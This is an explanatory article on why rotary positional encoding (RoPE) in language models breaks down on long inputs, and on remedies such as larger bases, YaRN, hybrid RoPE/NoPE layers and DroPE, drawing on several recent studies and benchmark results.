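In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, one slow pair contributes more to the attention score of the start-of-text marker than to that of any ordinary token. As the input grows, the marker's contribution falls and that of the earliest ordinary tokens rises until the two are equal at about 12,000 tokens. This estimate uses the vectors that Barbero and colleagues measured and ignores all other pairs. By this estimate, the head is safe within the model's context length of 8,192 tokens but not far beyond it. Its attention to the marker is an attention sink. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* also links RoPE's breakdown to sinks, which depend on queries and keys forming tight, separate clusters.

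The two studies agree once we account for frequency. In the letter bound, any rotation eventually closes the gap, and slower rotation only delays this. If the pair does not rotate, the possible gap stays at 0.29 for every length.

Even then, the right token's share of attention shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Suppose every wrong token has a letter next to the right one on the circle. To give the right token 90 percent of the attention, an unrotated head has to multiply its logits by 17 at length 17, by 31 at length 850 and by 55 at a length of one million. This is a much milder problem than false peaks because the factor grows only with the logarithm of the length, but a head with fixed weights cannot increase the factor by itself.

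### Stable preferences or precise positions

Most real heads combine many pairs, so a result about one pair does not show whether the others could help. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove a broader result that depends only on the length of the text. As texts grow, the probability that RoPE attention favours a much more distant position over a near one approaches one half, the same as guessing. So does the probability that a token scoring higher than another at one position scores lower at a different position. In their experiments, multiple heads and layers did not overcome these limits.

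Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculate how the two failures, semantic reversal and positional insensitivity, depend on a head's use of fast pairs. They hold a query and two keys fixed and compare the keys at every distance. A semantic reversal occurs at any distance where the key that was better at offset 0 is worse. Positional insensitivity occurs when moving a key by one token hardly changes its logit.

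Fast pairs prevent the second failure but cause the first. Over a long text, their combined contribution behaves like random noise with a mean near zero and a variance of $U^2/2$, where $U$ measures how strongly they affect the comparison. If the slow pairs give the better key a steady lead of 1 point, the noise reverses the preference at about 0.2 percent of distances when $U$ is 0.5, 8 percent when $U$ is 1, and 24 percent when $U$ is 2. Weakening the fast pairs protects the preference but blurs the difference between neighbouring positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a given comparison must suffer at least one of the two failures beyond some length.

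Across 49 long-context task settings in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning tasks were more exposed to semantic reversal, while tasks that required finding one of many labelled facts were more exposed to positional insensitivity. This complicates the idea that positional heads fail first, because whether the positional or the semantic side is weaker seems to depend on the task.

The measure is relative, however, because Wu and colleagues ranked the 49 settings separately for each weakness and compared the two ranks. A reasoning task with a high result is therefore more exposed to reversals than the other tasks, but reversals may not cause most of its errors. The two models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The clearest exceptions were three tasks that ask for the item just before or after a target. They ranked in the top three for semantic weakness in Qwen but between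 34th and 38th in Llama.

Changing the strength or rotation of fast pairs in selected heads raised accuracy in about two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points in Qwen and 25 in Llama. But Wu and colleagues report the best of several adjustments for each setting, measured on the same examples, so chance probably accounts for some of the gains. The results show that the balance between fast and slow pairs can matter, but they are a less reliable guide to how much a user could expect to gain.

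### Slowing the rotation

The simplest remedy is a larger RoPE base. Barbero and colleagues note that Llama 3 uses 500,000 instead of the original 10,000, and Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, uses 1 million. Over a context of 128,000 tokens, a pair that turns at 1/10,000 radian per token completes two full turns, while one that turns at 1/500,000 radian per token completes about 4 percent of a turn.

The larger base postpones the failure of a semantic head. If Gemma's apostrophe head had the same vectors with the larger base, the start marker would keep its lead for about 440,000 tokens instead of 12,000. But positional heads would have fewer fast pairs to use. In a head with 64 pairs, the number that turn at 0.1 radian per token or faster falls from 17 to 12. Du, Harris and colleagues likewise conclude that a larger base makes attention better at distinguishing tokens but worse at distinguishing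 positions.

Oka et al. (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that a larger base improved performance within the training range but reduced it beyond that range. This is probably because more pairs fail to complete a turn during training. With training inputs of 8,192 tokens, the number of such pairs rises from 14 to 29 of 64, and all of them reach new angles on longer inputs. A larger base is therefore most useful when developers also train on long texts.

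Other methods slow the rotation after training. Let $s$ be the new length divided by the training length. Position interpolation divides every frequency by $s$, so no offset produces an angle outside the training range. For a head built like the previous-token construction, the logit becomes

$$\sum_t \lVert k^{(t)}\rVert^2\cos\left(\left(\frac{r}{s}-1\right)\theta_t\right),$$

which peaks at $r=s$. Doubling the length would therefore make the head attend two tokens back instead of one, until further training corrected it. Two later methods avoid most of this damage. NTK-aware scaling slows fast pairs very little and slow pairs a lot, and YaRN leaves the fastest pairs unchanged and divides only the slower frequencies by the full $s$.

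These methods preserve positional heads but disrupt semantic ones, as Gelberg and colleagues showed in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With YaRN at twice the original length, a positional head kept nearly the same average attention pattern, but a semantic head divided its attention differently among tokens near a hidden fact. For example, slowing a pair's rotation from 0.001 to 0.0005 radians per token raises its match at offset 1,000 from 0.54 to 0.88, so the head scores distant tokens differently than it did in training.

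Gelberg and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. A slow pair that completes only part of a turn in training must rotate at least $s$ times slower to stay within the angles seen in training, and any such change affects the heads that use it. Their detailed illustration covers only one head of each kind, but results for a whole model are consistent with the argument. With YaRN, perplexity stayed steady on longer inputs, but the model could not find facts far back in the input. It performed about as well as a model whose input they had cut to the training length.

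Which heads fail first therefore depends partly on what is done to extend the model's context. In the small unmodified models, distant tokens disrupted the positional heads first. After YaRN scaling, positional heads are largely unaffected, but semantic heads change.

### Pairs and layers without rotation

A model can avoid the trade-off by treating the two kinds of head differently. One way is to stop rotating the slowest pairs, as $p$-RoPE does. A semantic head can then put the norm of its queries and keys into the unrotated pairs and match words equally well at any distance, while positional heads keep using the fast pairs. This removes the cause of failure in the theorem by Barbero and colleagues only if the semantic head avoids the rotating pairs.

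Barbero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a related explanation for why randomised positions help RoPE models. When the distance between the same two words changes from one training example to the next, a head can become less sensitive to distance by relying on the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions.

A more common approach is to leave the encoding out of some layers entirely. A previous-token head can then form in a RoPE layer, and an induction head in a NoPE layer can use its output to find a match at any distance. On longer inputs, the RoPE layers can be limited to nearby tokens, which keeps their rotation angles within the range seen in training. The NoPE layers can still attend to the whole text because they don't use rotation angles.

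Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained such mixtures with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Models with three RoPE layers for every NoPE layer had lower loss than RoPE-only models at the training length and did better on longer texts. For the longer tests, Liu and colleagues restricted RoPE attention to the nearest 4,000 tokens and multiplied the NoPE logits by

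$$\frac{\ln n}{\ln L},$$

where $n$ is the current length and $L$ the training length. This counters the thinning of attention. In the earlier example, a token with a lead of 7 points received only 18 percent of the attention among 5,000 tokens. With a training length of 512, the scaling raises its lead to 9.6 points and its share to 74 percent.

The mixture also clearly outperformed models that relied on a form of NTK scaling. When Liu and colleagues mixed RoPE and NoPE heads within each layer, a three-to-one ratio usually worked best, and larger shares of NoPE weakened performance on long inputs. NoPE heads found the relevant tokens more often but spread their attention more widely, while RoPE heads were more focused and reduced the noise.

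They also tried replacing the RoPE layers with two more efficient kinds of attention. Sliding-window attention reads only the last 128 tokens, while linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of storing every key and value. Sliding windows did better on texts longer than those in training, but linear attention overtook them after the models had trained further on texts of 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that larger windows helped the sliding-window models benefit from this extra training. A short window may make a model depend too much on nearby text to learn much from distant tokens.

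According to Liu and colleagues, Kimi K3 (2026) and the older Jamba leave RoPE out of their full-attention layers. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* cites 2025 reports by Cohere and Meta AI for models that omit RoPE in selected layers or combine it with sliding windows. Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2 also mix full attention with sliding windows, and Qwen3.5 mixes it with linear attention. This mixing doesn't by itself mean that the full-attention layers lack positional encoding.

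### Removing the encoding after training

The most radical remedy, which Gelberg and colleagues call DroPE, is to train a model with RoPE and then remove every rotation. Semantic heads no longer lose their matches as distance grows. But a previous-token head with identical keys now gives every token the same logit, so its attention no longer peaks on the previous token. The model has to replace such heads with ones that use position information from the causal mask, so DroPE includes a short period of training at the original length after removing the rotations.

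SmolLM, an open model with 360 million parameters, regained more than 95 percent of its performance on short tasks after training on fewer than 5 billion more tokens, about 0.8 percent of the number used in its original training. Gelberg and colleagues did not examine which heads replaced the positional ones.

One experiment compared DroPE with other methods on inputs twice the training length. The models each had half a billion parameters and had trained on 16 billion tokens. Each test hid labelled facts in a long text. The model had to find the facts for several labels, the fact for one label among many, or all the facts that shared one label. The table shows the percentage of successes in 500 trials.

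| Method | Several labels | One of many labels | Several facts, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unmodified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE, YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RoPE and NoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

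Position interpolation failed completely, which fits the calculation that it moves every previous-token head's peak, although unfamiliar semantic matches could also have contributed. ALiBi's low scores fit its heads' bias toward nearby text. DroPE did best on all three tests but still missed more than half of the facts on each. The model with mixed layers beat unmodified RoPE, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but did worse than plain NoPE.

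Gelberg and colleagues also applied DroPE to larger models that others had already trained. They tested three models on two question-answering tasks and one summarisation task: SmolLM with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. In each model, DroPE's average score was 3 to 4 points higher than the best rescaling method's. In Llama 2, DroPE scored 26.1 and NTK-aware scaling scored 21.9. The DroPE versions had received extra training, 20 billion tokens for the two larger models, while the rescaled versions had received none. These results show that removing the positional encoding works well without long training texts. They don't show that it beats the usual procedure, because developers normally train a model on long texts after rescaling it.
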